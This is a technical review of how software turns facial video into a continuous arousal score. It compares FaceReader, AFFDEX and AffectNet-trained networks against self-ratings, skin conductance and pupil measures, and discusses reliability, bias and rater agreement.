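# Automated facial-expression analysis as a continuous measure of arousal: reliability, bias and agreement with physiological signals

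## What arousal is, and what the face, the skin and the pupil can show of it

Automated facial-expression analysis uses software to convert video of a face into numbers that describe its expression. Some programs produce a facial arousal score, a number for each frame or short window of video that represents how activated or calm the person is, as distinct from how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. Researchers and companies plot this score over time as a continuous measure of arousal in students, drivers or audiences. Older measures of arousal include self-ratings, electrodes that detect sweating on the palm, and eye trackers that record the width of the pupil.

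Suppose a man watches a frightening film and his face barely moves. Electrodes on his palm register a burst of sweating at each scare, and afterwards he rates his arousal 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. An onlooker who sees only a silent recording of his face would probably call him calm, and software analysing the same recording would probably give him a low score. These results can all be correct because they measure different kinds of arousal. The man reports felt arousal, the state as he experiences it. The onlooker judges perceived arousal, how activated he looks. The electrodes record physiological arousal, the activity of the nerves and organs that ready the body for action. The software uses the same recording as the onlooker, so its score is closest to perceived arousal, and only experiments can establish whether it also tracks the other two.

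Psychologists have long disagreed about how typical such a viewer is. Winton, Putnam and Krauss (1984) describe both sides in *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion*. Experiments by Buck and colleagues found that people whose faces observers could read easily had smaller skin responses, as if emotion that didn't show on the face came out in the body. Lanzetta, Kleck and colleagues found the reverse, since people told to hide their reactions to electric shocks also sweated less. Winton and colleagues compared 20 men and found correlations between .06 and .30, none of them significant. Twenty people are too few to settle the matter, and a comparison between people doesn't show whether facial and bodily responses rise and fall together within one person. The film experiments examine that question.

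### Two dimensions and one rating scale

The usual model of emotional states has two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sleepy to activated). Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged states around a circle on these axes, with pleasure at 0 degrees, arousal at 90, displeasure at 180 and sleepiness at 270. He placed mixed states between these, with excitement at 45 degrees, distress at 135, depression at 225 and relaxation at 315. Fear and excitement are both high in arousal and differ mainly in valence.

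For his first evidence, Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and arrange the categories in a circle. Ten of them produced exactly the order he had predicted. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, grouped the words by similarity, and a statistical map of their groupings looked almost the same. These tasks show how people think about emotion. To study what people feel, Russell used data from 343 students who had rated how well a long list of adjectives described them that day. Two components accounted for 45.8% of the variation in the 28 items, and the words again fell roughly in a circle. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, add that the same two dimensions appear in ratings of facial expressions. This makes the model convenient, but it is easy to confuse a rating of one's own state with a rating of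 a stranger's face, because both use axes with the same names.

Researchers often measure felt arousal with the Self-Assessment Manikin, a row of simple figures running from calm to agitated, from which the person picks the one closest to how they feel. This takes seconds, but it either interrupts the person or relies on memory, and it yields one number per picture or scene. Single ratings are also noisy. Russell estimated the reliability of a one-item arousal scale at .32, compared with .51 for pleasure. His items concerned mood over a day, so the reliability may be different for reactions to pictures. If it is also .32 for those, even a perfect measure of felt arousal could not correlate with the ratings above about .57, the square root of .32.

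### What the face shows

Psychologists describe facial movement with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides it into action units (AUs), each a single visible movement. AU 12 is the pull of the lip corners in a smile, and AU 4 is the lowering of the brows. A trained coder notes which units appear and how strongly. The system has no action unit for arousal, so any arousal score derived from it is an interpretation of the movements.

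Facial electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the electrical activity of facial muscles, and can detect contractions too slight to see. Most emotion research with this method measures two muscles: the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the lip corners, and the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brows together. Both are mainly markers of valence. *Read My Face* (Höfling, Gerdes et al., 2020) summarises earlier work showing that corrugator activity rises in unpleasant states and falls in pleasant ones, while the zygomaticus becomes active in pleasant ones.

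Facial activity can also vary with emotional intensity, not just valence. *Effects of Picture Content and Intensity on Affective Physiological Response* reports that corrugator reactions, like skin conductance, grew with the emotional intensity of pictures. Winton and colleagues found a similar pattern in observers' ratings of faces. A hidden camera filmed male students as they looked at 25 slides, which included landscapes, sexual photographs and severe injuries. Each man rated how pleasant every slide was, and six judges per man later rated his face for pleasantness and intensity. Judged pleasantness rose steadily with the man's own rating, while judged intensity and skin response were both highest at the two extremes of that rating. The skin response averaged about 1 micromho for the injury slides and 1.2 for the sexual ones, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for the other three kinds.

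So the observers' ratings broadly matched the electrode recordings on which slides were strong. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The men never rated their own arousal, so the comparison leaves out felt arousal. The difference in judged intensity was also small, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale between the injury slides and the milder kinds. And the judges saw 30-second clips in which the men began to talk about the slide after ten seconds, and talking moves the face a great deal for reasons unrelated to arousal. When other judges saw only the first ten seconds, the kinds of slide no longer differed significantly in judged intensity, although the U-shaped relation to the men's pleasantness ratings remained.

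### How sweating and pupil responses arise

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the organs without deliberate control, has a sympathetic branch that prepares the body for action and a parasympathetic branch that dominates at rest. *Pupil Response to Affective Stimuli*, a study of young children, describes how a threatening or attractive cue activates the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, which acts through the hypothalamus on the sympathetic nerves. These nerves control the sweat glands in the palm. Because sweat conducts electricity, a small fixed voltage between two electrodes drives more current through the skin when the glands become active, and the recorder shows a rise in skin conductance.

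Skin conductance rises slowly. In the slide experiment by Winton and colleagues, the first response peaked between one and five seconds after a slide appeared. A second wave followed at five to eleven seconds, and they tentatively attributed it to anticipation of the signal to speak. A third began at about twelve seconds, when the men spoke. Only the first wave clearly reflects the impact of the picture, so the meaning of a measurement depends on the time window chosen. Researchers also distinguish these brief responses from the overall level of skin conductance, which drifts over minutes.

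Skin conductance can rise for reasons other than emotion. Sweating cools the body, so a warm room or recent exertion can raise conductance. The later waves in that experiment suggest that speaking and waiting to respond also raise it. Hand movement disturbs the contact between electrode and skin and can produce a false rise or fall. Höfling and colleagues list lower sensitivity to motion artefacts as one advantage of video over electrodes.

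The pupil has a more complicated nerve supply. A dilator muscle, under sympathetic control, widens it, and a sphincter muscle, under parasympathetic control, narrows it. Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008) explain in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation* that the pupil can therefore widen because sympathetic activity has risen or because parasympathetic activity has fallen, and that its diameter alone does not show which. Their recordings show the usual timing. The pupil first narrows in response to the light, reaching its smallest size between 0.6 and 1.6 seconds after a picture appears, and differences that depend on the emotional content emerge from about two seconds.

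Light is the largest confound in pupil measurements, and contrast and colour matter as well. Films are especially difficult because a director may shoot the frightening scenes in near darkness, which would widen the pupils of a viewer who felt nothing. Mental effort also widens the pupil. Michel, Kosel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the dynamic interplay of cognitive load and emotional arousal*, use pupil diameter as their indicator of mental effort and measure arousal from the face, while Bradley and colleagues treat pupil diameter as a measure of emotional arousal. Either interpretation can be reasonable. Someone quietly viewing pictures has little to work out, but a student with a hard problem may be both straining and upset, and pupil diameter does not distinguish between the two.

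### The picture-viewing experiments

Skin conductance is used as a reference for arousal largely because of experiments in which people look at photographs chosen to span the valence and arousal axes. In *Looking at pictures*, Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993) showed each colour photograph for six seconds. They recorded zygomaticus and corrugator muscle activity, heart rate and skin conductance, and had the same viewers rate the pictures for pleasure and arousal. They then ranked 21 pictures for each person from least to most arousing, using that person's own ratings.

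When Lang and colleagues pooled their viewers, skin conductance rose with arousal rank, with a correlation of .81 across ranks, compared with .67 in an earlier study from 1989. The relationship was much weaker in individuals. Arousal ratings and skin responses correlated positively in 77% of viewers, but the correlation was significant in only 33%, even on a lenient one-sided test that required a correlation above .37. Part of the gap is noise, which averaging over many people removes but which remains when following a single person. Skin responses in this experiment also varied with valence, and were larger for more unpleasant pictures (a correlation of −.52 with pleasantness).

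Lang and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which groups variables that vary together, on all the measures in the same data. Facial muscle activity fell on the valence factor, with heart rate and ratings of pleasure. Skin conductance grouped with ratings of arousal and interest and with the time people chose to spend looking. This is awkward for measuring arousal from the face. The study recorded only two facial muscles, though, and software that registers movement all over the face might pick up something those two miss. Anyone who proposes a facial arousal score has to demonstrate that it does.

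The pictures' pleasantness and arousal ratings had almost no linear correlation (−.05), but very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures both tended to be more arousing than those in the middle. A program that detected only strong smiles and strong frowns, and added them up, would therefore show some agreement with arousal ratings even though it measured only the strength of valence.

Bradley and colleagues measured how the pupil responds to emotional pictures, as the 1993 experiment had done for skin conductance. A famous claim from 1960 held that pupils widen at pleasant pictures and shrink at unpleasant ones, but it rested on as few as five people and five pictures, and others had trouble repeating it. The new experiment used 27 students and 96 pictures of people, 32 each pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. On a standard set of ratings, the pleasant and unpleasant pictures had similar mean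 arousal (5.5 and 5.9), and the neutral ones had less (3.4). The researchers converted every picture to greyscale and matched the three sets for brightness. They then averaged the pupil's width from two to six seconds after each picture appeared and subtracted its width in the second before.

Bradley and colleagues found that pupils widened more for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, with no significant difference between pleasant and unpleasant (p = .09). Skin conductance followed the same pattern, less sharply. Heart rate instead slowed by 1.76 beats per minute for unpleasant pictures and by about half that for pleasant and neutral ones. They concluded that during picture viewing the pupil mostly reflects activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which also drives the sweat glands.

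In an analysis picture by picture, skin conductance still predicted pupil change after the researchers had removed the effect of brightness, F(1,92) = 10.5, and explained about a tenth of the remaining variation between pictures. Brightness was by far the stronger predictor because individual pictures within each set differed in brightness, even though the three sets were matched for it. The arousal ratings came from the picture library, and hence from other people, whereas Lang and colleagues had used each viewer's own ratings.

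McCulloch, Dalmaijer and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in pupil size during self-reported experiences of disgust, sadness, fear, anger*, had 200 participants in two studies rate their own emotions after images and sounds. Wider pupils were most consistently associated with disgust and sadness. The association was weaker for happiness and appeared late for fear, while anger was associated with narrower pupils in one of the two studies. These results are hard to explain if pupil size reflects only arousal, since sadness sits below the midpoint of Russell's arousal axis and anger well above it. In another experiment, reported in *Ability to Maintain Internal Arousal and Motivation Modulates Brain Responses to Emotions*, negative pictures widened the pupil strongly compared with neutral ones, but positive pictures did not (p = .45). The choice of pictures may partly explain this difference,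 since pleasant pictures are often mild.

Skin conductance and pupil diameter are therefore reasonable references for physiological arousal when researchers average over many trials and control the light, but they can be wrong for a single person at a single moment. When a facial score disagrees with them, either the score or the reference may be wrong.

### What has to be true for the score to be a measurement

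Two terms from the theory of testing help here. Reliability is the consistency of scores over repetitions of the measurement. In the classical model, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T, the average over all possible repetitions, and a random error E. Reliability is then the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Using the formula requires deciding what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition is universally correct and that the investigator has to choose one that suits the intended use. Software may return identical numbers when it processes the same video file twice, but this perfect reliability is trivial. Repeating the measurement with a second camera, different lighting or another showing of the film is a harder test.

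*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use. By this definition, a piece of software cannot be valid in general. A facial arousal score might be good enough to compare two advertisements over hundreds of viewers but useless for deciding whether one driver is under stress. Under the Standards, a customer who uses the score for a purpose that the maker's evidence does not cover is responsible for supplying evidence for that use.

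High reliability does not guarantee validity. If a program scores heavy brows as tension, it will score a person with heavy brows too high every time. Lee and Harris point out that such bias can lower validity without lowering reliability. When the bias differs from person to person, it can even raise the reliability coefficient, because it adds stable differences that the formula counts as true variation.

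Anyone who treats a facial arousal score as a measurement of a person's arousal makes five claims: that the software detects facial movement, that the movement reflects arousal and not only valence, that the score is repeatable, that it means the same thing for different people, and that it tracks changes in arousal within one person. The Standards advise breaking an interpretation into claims like these, and state that strong support for one does not reduce the need for evidence on the rest.

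Detection is the easiest to check. Researchers can compare the software's output with a record of which muscles moved, taken from trained human coders or facial EMG. The Standards call for checking whether human judges apply the intended criteria or are swayed by something irrelevant, such as handwriting when they mark essays. Shadows, head angle or glasses could similarly distort the software's output.

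Testing whether the movement reflects arousal requires both convergent and discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing, so the researcher has to specify which kind of arousal is meant. Self-ratings measure felt arousal, observers' ratings measure perceived arousal, and skin conductance and the pupil measure physiological arousal. Discriminant evidence is the absence of agreement with measures of something else, here above all valence. The most informative comparisons hold valence steady and vary arousal, for example with mildly and intensely unpleasant pictures. The Standards also describe two ways in which a score can fail to measure what it should. It can leave out part of what it is meant to cover, as a facial score does with the still-faced viewer, or it can include unrelated things, such as chewing and speech.

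A researcher tests repeatability by measuring again under conditions that should not change the score. This is difficult with arousal because it changes quickly. The Standards give mood as an example of a state that may change from one day to the next, so scores on two successive days do not count as repetitions. Similarly, someone watching a frightening film for the second time may be calmer because they know when the scare is coming, and a lower score would then be correct.

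A score means the same thing across people only if two people in the same state get the same score, whatever their age, skin colour, sex or resting face. Neutral faces offer a simple test, because if a program scores one person's relaxed face higher than another's, the difference does not come from their arousal. A pooled reliability figure can hide a group for whom the score works badly. The Standards recommend estimating reliability separately for relevant groups where samples are large enough.

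Testing whether the score tracks changes within one person requires recording it alongside a reference signal from that person over time, and allowing for the seconds between a cause and the sweating it produces. Agreement across people or pictures does not show that the score tracks these changes. Even for skin conductance, the 1993 experiment found a correlation of .81 when viewers were pooled, but only a third of them showed a significant result individually. A teacher or a safety system that monitors one face at a time depends on the individual result.

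## How software turns video of a face into an arousal score

Programs that produce a facial arousal score follow similar steps. They find the face in each frame, locate landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, estimate facial movements or other features of the image, calculate a score from these estimates and usually smooth the results over time. They differ mainly in how they calculate the score. Some apply a fixed formula to action units, while others use a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to predict the arousal rating that a person would give the face. The two methods can give different scores for the same smile.

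### From video frames to action units

*AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps for AFFDEX, Affectiva's toolkit, which market researchers use to analyse people watching advertisements. Its face detector runs only every half second because searching the whole frame takes a lot of computation. In between, a smaller network follows each face by locating four landmarks in every frame (the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin). The software uses these landmarks to estimate which way the head is pointing and to level the face, which it then shrinks to 96 by 96 pixels. The Dutch company Noldus launched FaceReader in 2007. According to Noldus' *FaceReader methodology note*, the software fits a model of almost 500 key points to the face, but the network that recognises expressions and action units works directly on the pixels.

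Two more networks in AFFDEX estimate 20 action units. Affectiva trained them on about 41,000 videos of people watching advertisements, in which trained coders had marked the action units. Most action units are rare in spontaneous video, so a network could be right most of the time by always predicting "absent". Bishay and colleagues therefore trained one network on equal numbers of positive and negative examples of each unit. Balancing breaks up natural combinations, such as raised cheeks with a smile, so they trained the second network on samples that kept these combinations. The first network works better for the rarest units and the second for the rest.

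The resulting numbers measure different things in different programs. Affectiva's coders marked whether an action unit was present, and AFFDEX gives a confidence score for each one. FaceReader gives an intensity from 0 to 1. In Noldus' *FaceReader* technical specifications, a trace of movement starts at 0.1, a slight movement at 0.217, a pronounced one at 0.334, a severe one at 0.622 and the maximum grade at 0.910. A faint but unmistakable smile could therefore get a high confidence score from AFFDEX and a low intensity from FaceReader.

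Estimates from single frames are jittery. AFFDEX averages each action unit over neighbouring frames and subtracts a baseline taken from earlier frames, which reduces false readings caused by glasses, hats or hands. It then passes the result through an S-shaped curve that acts as a soft threshold to limit false alarms.

Smoothing makes the curve easier to read but distorts brief events. Suppose a program averages the score over the past second of video, recorded at 30 frames per second. A flinch that raises the raw score by 0.6 for a fifth of a second would raise the smoothed score by only 0.12, and slower changes would appear about half a second late. Frame rate also matters. FaceReader can analyse every frame of a recording, but in live use it typically analyses 5 to 10 frames per second, so the same flinch would appear in only one or two frames.

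When FaceReader cannot fit its model to a face, it writes "FIT-FAILED" in the log instead of a score. Noldus' *Reference Manual* advises users to keep the head within 30 degrees of the camera and hands away from the face. A viewer who looks away or covers their eyes at a frightening scene may therefore have no score for that moment.

### The FaceReader rule

FaceReader calculates arousal from 20 inputs, which Noldus lists in the methodology note. Nineteen are the intensities of action units: five of the brows and eyelids (AUs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7), two of the cheeks and nose (AUs 6 and 9), nine of the lips (AUs 10, 12, 14, 15, 18, 20, 23, 24 and 25) and three of the chin and jaw (AUs 17, 26 and 27). The last input is the inverse of AU 43, closed eyes. The software averages the three highest:

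facial arousal score = (highest + second highest + third highest) / 3

In a broad smile, the lip corners might rise (AU 12 at 0.8), the lips part (AU 25 at 0.7) and the cheeks lift (AU 6 at 0.6). Before accounting for AU 43, the arousal score is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.70. A grimace with lowered brows (AU 4 at 0.8), a raised upper lip (AU 10 at 0.7) and a wrinkled nose (AU 9 at 0.6) gets the same score. FaceReader separates the two by valence, which it calculates as the intensity of "happy" minus the intensity of the strongest negative expression.

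A smile and a grimace can correctly receive equal scores, because pleasant and unpleasant states can be equally arousing. Sadness is a more serious problem, because a face with lowered lip corners (AU 15 at 0.8), raised inner brows (AU 1 at 0.7) and slightly lowered brows (AU 4 at 0.6) also scores 0.70, although Russell placed depression in the low-arousal half of his circle. A yawn also gets a high score because it stretches the mouth wide open. Closing the eyes is the only movement in the formula that can lower the score, so the formula cannot account for other facial movements that convey low arousal.

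The software inverts the value of AU 43 because closed eyes indicate low arousal, according to Noldus' *FaceReader 10* help page on the arousal chart. Neither this page nor the methodology note gives a formula for the inversion, but the natural reading is 1 minus the value of AU 43. If so, open eyes contribute 1 and are always one of the three values averaged. A completely still face with open eyes would then score 0.33, and a full blink would briefly remove that contribution.

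The inversion could also mean a minus sign in front of AU 43. Open eyes would then contribute 0 and closed eyes a negative number, which could never be among the three highest, so AU 43 would have no effect. This fits Noldus' description of 0 as an inactive face, but leaves no reason to include AU 43. A user can test this by analysing a video of a still face with open eyes. The score should settle near 0 under this reading and near 0.33 under the other.

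The table applies both readings to invented but plausible intensities. All the faces have open eyes except the yawn.

| Face | Strongest movements | Score if open eyes contribute 0 | Score if open eyes contribute 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still face | None | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Broad smile | AU 12 at 0.8, AU 25 at 0.7, AU 6 at 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Grimace | AU 4 at 0.8, AU 10 at 0.7, AU 9 at 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
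| Sad face | AU 15 at 0.8, AU 1 at 0.7, AU 4 at 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Calm speech, mid-word | AU 25 at 0.6, AU 26 at 0.5, AU 18 at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Chewing | AU 26 at 0.5, AU 24 at 0.4, AU 17 at 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Yawn, eyes closed | AU 25 at 0.9, AU 27 at 0.9, AU 7 at 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Speech and chewing raise the score well above that of a still face because 12 of the 20 inputs concern the lips, jaw or chin. Someone who calmly describes a picture parts the lips (AU 25), drops the jaw (AU 26) and puckers the lips (AU 18), and the score rises and falls with the syllables. FaceReader can detect talking from how often AU 25 rises and falls, although Noldus warns that other expressions that open and close the lips at a similar rate can be mistaken for talking. A separate module recognises chewing from the motion of the mouth and jaw. The arousal formula uses neither result, so researchers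 have to exclude periods of talking and chewing themselves. Excluding speech can introduce another bias if people talk more when they are excited.

Random error also raises the score, because the rule averages only the three highest values. Suppose the software's estimates for the 19 uninverted action units of a still face vary independently and evenly between 0 and 0.1. Their average is 0.05, but the three highest average 0.09. A poor image that adds noise to many action units could therefore raise the score of someone who hasn't moved. The rule also ignores everything below the third-highest value, so a face with three movements at 0.7 gets the same score as a face with ten at 0.7.

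### Which rule applied in which version

FaceReader has not always calculated arousal in this way. Höfling and colleagues used version 7 in their 2020 experiment and give its rule in a footnote. For each action unit, the software subtracted the average over the past 60 seconds from the current value and replaced negative results with zero:

corrected value = max(0, current value − average of the past 60 seconds)

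It then averaged the five highest corrected values. The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of action units that are always active in a particular face.

Under the current rule, the broad smile keeps its score of 0.70 (again leaving AU 43 aside) for as long as the person holds it. Under the version 7 rule, the smile starts at (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.42, drops to 0.21 after half a minute, when the average has risen halfway to the smile's level, and reaches 0 after a full minute. Version 7 therefore measured how far facial activity exceeded its recent level, and it would score a viewer who smiled steadily through a comedy as unaroused by the end. The subtraction also cancelled most of any constant contribution from open eyes, which the current rule does not do.

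Noldus's specifications for version 10 state that arousal depends on the "activation of Action Units and volatility", but the methodology note and the help page give the three-highest rule for the same version and do not mention volatility. The word fits the version 7 rule, which responds to change, so it may be left over from an older edition, though this is a guess. The explicit formula in the other two documents is better evidence of how version 10 works.

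It is unclear when the arousal formula changed, because the list of changes since version 7 in Noldus's manual does not include a new one. Versions 8 and 9 could have used either formula or a different one, so researchers comparing studies from those years need to get the formula from Noldus or from the manual for that version. The list does include a change to the inputs that also affects arousal scores. From version 9.1.8, FaceReader gives slightly lower intensities for action units, because earlier versions could grade an inactive unit as a trace. Noldus advises against combining data from different versions, and researchers who upgrade the software halfway through a study could mistake the effect of the upgrade for a drop in arousal.

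Calibration may not solve these problems. Noldus' *FaceReader 10* help page on continuous calibration describes correcting the intensities of expressions such as "happy" and "angry", but the arousal score uses action units.

### Networks trained on arousal ratings

In the second route, people rate faces and a network learns to predict their ratings. The most widely used source of ratings, AffectNet, contains about 400,000 facial images labelled by 12 annotators, according to *CAGE* by Wagner, Mätzler and colleagues. Each image has an emotion category and values for valence and arousal, both on scales from −1 to 1. The annotators saw only pictures of strangers, so a network trained on their ratings learns perceived arousal.

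Happy and neutral faces make up about 70% of the AffectNet training images, and Wagner and colleagues found that these two categories have similar median arousal. A network that reproduces the annotators' ratings well should therefore give a typical smiling face about the same arousal score as a neutral one, whereas the FaceReader rule would give the smile a much higher score. A researcher who switched from FaceReader to such a network could see the arousal score for a funny advertisement drop from high to unremarkable even if the audience reacted in the same way.

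Aff-Wild2, another common dataset, has around 550 videos. The organisers of a research competition use it to test estimates of valence and arousal. Many of the videos show conversations. Bishay and colleagues left these out when they tested AFFDEX on emotion categories because they had not tuned it for talking faces.

During training, the network predicts ratings for a batch of images, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the predictions are from the human ratings. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss and repeats the process with another batch. Wagner and colleagues used batches of 128 images and, for their best valence and arousal model, combined two terms:

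loss = CCC loss + 3 × mean squared error

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) measures agreement between two sets of numbers, and the usual CCC loss is 1 − CCC. For ratings with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and predictions with mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂, where r is their correlation,

CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Suppose the arousal ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, and a network's prediction for each image is on the same side of the average as the true rating but only half as far from it. The correlation is 1, but the CCC is 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8. The mean squared error is 0.04, so the loss is (1 − 0.8) + 3 × 0.04 = 0.32. A network that gives every image the average rating has a CCC of 0, a mean squared error of 0.16 and a loss of 1.48. Predicting close to the average avoids large errors, but the CCC term increases the loss when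 predictions vary too little.

The loss compares separate images in a batch, so it rewards a network for detecting that one face looks more aroused than another, but not for following the rise and fall of arousal in one person. Using such a network to produce a continuous curve therefore relies on an ability that was not directly tested in training.

This limitation is greatest in single-frame models such as the one in CAGE, which score each frame of a video as if it were an unrelated photograph. A mouth open in the middle of a vowel can look much like a gasp. A temporal model takes in a sequence of frames, so it could in principle learn that speech has a rhythm and that a startled expression appears suddenly. Training it requires video with ratings that change over time, which is harder to collect than ratings of photographs. Averaging a single-frame model's output across frames reduces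 jitter, but the network still receives no information about movement.

SeetaPsych, an open-source toolkit released in September 2026, also scores single images. It takes a cropped and aligned 256 by 256 pixel colour image and estimates seven expression categories, 16 action units, valence and arousal (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SeetaPsych v1.0*). The developers first trained a general network to represent facial movement. It learned to fill in hidden parts of AffectNet images and then, from two other datasets, to separate facial movement from identity and head position. The developers then froze this network and trained two branches on top of it, one for expressions and one for action units.

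Zeng and colleagues trained the arousal branch last, on the AffectNet ratings, and prevented this training from altering the other two branches. The arousal branch receives only the features that those branches extract, not the image. They reason that a mapping from these features is easier to learn than one directly from the image, because the expression gives a rough position on the valence and arousal axes and the action units refine it.

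SeetaPsych therefore uses action units, as FaceReader does, but learns from the ratings how much weight to give each one. If annotators tend to see little arousal in lowered lip corners, the network can learn to give that action unit a low or even negative weight, which the FaceReader formula cannot do. However, the resulting rule cannot be read as a simple formula, and the network also learns the annotators' prejudices. Its 16 action units do not include AU 43, so it has no explicit measure of closed eyes, although the features may contain some information about them. Both toolkits can also estimate heart rate from video, but neither uses it in the facial arousal score.

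### Why AFFDEX engagement is not an arousal scale

AFFDEX has no output called arousal. iMotions, whose research software includes AFFDEX, lists emotions, action units, valence, engagement, head position and blinking as its facial measures, and offers skin conductance as a separate recording. Researchers who want an arousal curve from AFFDEX may be tempted to use engagement, because engagement and valence resemble the two axes of Russell's model.

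Affectiva's *Emotion AI 101* (2017) defines engagement, or "Expressiveness", as a measure of facial muscle activation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted sum of 11 movements: inner brow raise, outer brow raise, brow furrow, cheek raise, nose wrinkle, lowered lip corners, chin raise, lip press, open mouth, lip suck and smile. Bishay and colleagues describe the newer version as a normalised weighted sum of action units in the upper and lower face, reasoning that a person whose face reacts more is more engaged. Neither account gives the weights or mentions any arousal ratings used to set them.

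The score therefore measures expressiveness, or how active the face is. *Quantified Facial Temporal-Expressiveness Dynamics for Affect Analysis* (2020) treats expressiveness as a separate quantity and combines action units, landmarks, head position and gaze into a score for each frame. A motionless face would score close to zero whether the person was terrified, absorbed or half asleep. The name "engagement" makes misreading more likely because neuroscientists often equate engagement with alertness or arousal, which they measure from the brain or body.

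FaceReader's arousal score and AFFDEX's engagement score are similar despite their different names, since both combine visible facial movements by a fixed formula. They can still rank faces differently. In a simplified version, engagement is the average of 11 movements, and arousal is the average of the three highest, with AU 43 left out. A face with all 11 movements at 0.3 scores 0.30 on both. A face with three of these movements at 0.7 and the rest at zero scores only 0.19 on engagement but 0.70 on arousal. The second face therefore ranks below the first on engagement and above it on arousal.

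### What each score measures by construction

The current FaceReader score measures the strength of the most active movements in a face at a given moment. Its maker, Noldus, similarly describes it as showing whether the participant's face is active, and acknowledges that FaceReader does not distinguish between acted and felt expressions. AFFDEX engagement is a weighted total of a chosen set of movements. A network trained on AffectNet estimates the arousal rating that the annotators would have given to a single frame, so it is the only one of the three that directly targets perceived arousal. None of the three scores was built using measures of felt or physiological arousal.

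The scales also have different zero points. AFFDEX gives 0 to a face without detectable movement, and so does FaceReader if open eyes contribute nothing. On the AffectNet scale, neutral faces centre on 0, and faces that look sleepy or subdued can fall below it. The still-faced viewer of the frightening film would therefore be at the bottom of the AFFDEX scale but near the middle of the AffectNet scale. Rescaling both to 0–100 would not make them comparable, because a score of 0 would mean a still face on the AFFDEX scale but a face that looks deeply inactive on the AffectNet scale.

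## Tests against human raters and facial coders

Most tests of facial arousal scores compare them with human judgements of the same faces. Raters judge how aroused a person looks, and certified coders record which action units moved. Comparing the software's output with the coders' records tests whether it detects movement correctly, before anyone interprets that movement as arousal.

### How people label arousal

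An arousal label can describe a photograph, a short clip or one moment in a longer video. AffectNet's 12 annotators rated about 400,000 photographs. Even with only one person rating each image, that was about 33,000 per annotator, which made it hard to average several people's ratings of the same image.

*From Affect to Complex Behavior* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged version of Aff-Wild2, with 594 videos of 584 people and a label for each of its 2,993,081 frames. Judging each frame separately, at five seconds a frame, would take one rater more than 4,000 hours. Four experts instead followed the method of FEELTRACE, a tool from 2000 for rating perceived emotion in real time. The rater moves a pointer while watching the video as the person's apparent state changes, and the computer records the pointer's position. In Aff-Wild2 the arousal scale runs from −1 to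 1.

Live ratings lag behind the face because the rater has to notice a change, decide how large it is and move the pointer. If arousal rises and falls in a regular wave, a delay of d seconds lowers the correlation between the true curve and the rater's curve to cos(360° × d / T), where T is the length of one cycle in seconds. A two-second delay lowers the correlation to .98 for a one-minute cycle and to .50 for a 12-second cycle. Kollias and colleagues give no figure for the delay in Aff-Wild2. A network that analyses long stretches of video could learn to reproduce the raters' delay, since that would improve its score. The delay would then complicate aligning the network's curve with skin conductance.

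Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability because their individual errors partly cancel. If one person's ratings have a reliability of .50, the average of k raters has a reliability of k × .50 / (1 + (k − 1) × .50), which gives .80 for four raters and .92 for eleven. Kollias and colleagues do not report how well their four experts agreed on arousal or valence, so readers can use the competition results to rank the programs but cannot tell how close the best one comes to a second human rater.

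The raters are usually strangers to the person in the video. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 datasets, of which 13 relied on outside observers alone, six combined observers with self-ratings, and the rest used only self-ratings. The review considers observer ratings more consistent than self-ratings and better suited to comparing people, but warns that observers can misread what someone feels and may have cultural biases. Datasets built from YouTube videos, such as Aff-Wild2, have to rely on observers because researchers can't ask the people in the videos how they felt.

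### How closely software matches the ratings

Researchers usually score the match with the CCC, which is lower than the correlation when predictions have the wrong mean or spread. A prediction with the right mean and perfect correlation but half the true spread scores 0.8, as in the earlier example. One with the right spread that is always one standard deviation too high scores 2 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.67, even though it follows every rise and fall. This constant error wouldn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know when one person's arousal changes.

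The CCC can also overstate how well a program tracks changes over time. Suppose half of the variance in the ratings lies between videos, because some people look livelier than others throughout, and a program predicts each video's correct average for every frame. If the frames of all videos are pooled, the program scores 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 without detecting any change within a video. Kollias and colleagues report one figure for a test set of 162 videos and do not say whether they pooled the frames. If they did, a good result could come largely from distinguishing lively people from placid ones.

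On AffectNet's photographs, the best models reach a CCC of about 0.6 for arousal. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, lists a 2024 model with 0.643 for arousal and 0.729 for valence. For each model, Zeng and colleagues give a single figure covering both valence and arousal, 0.59 for SeetaPsych and 0.60 for the best of three models they compared it with. The 2024 model may have scored lower on arousal than on valence because annotators agreed less about arousal, or because a still face carries less information about it.

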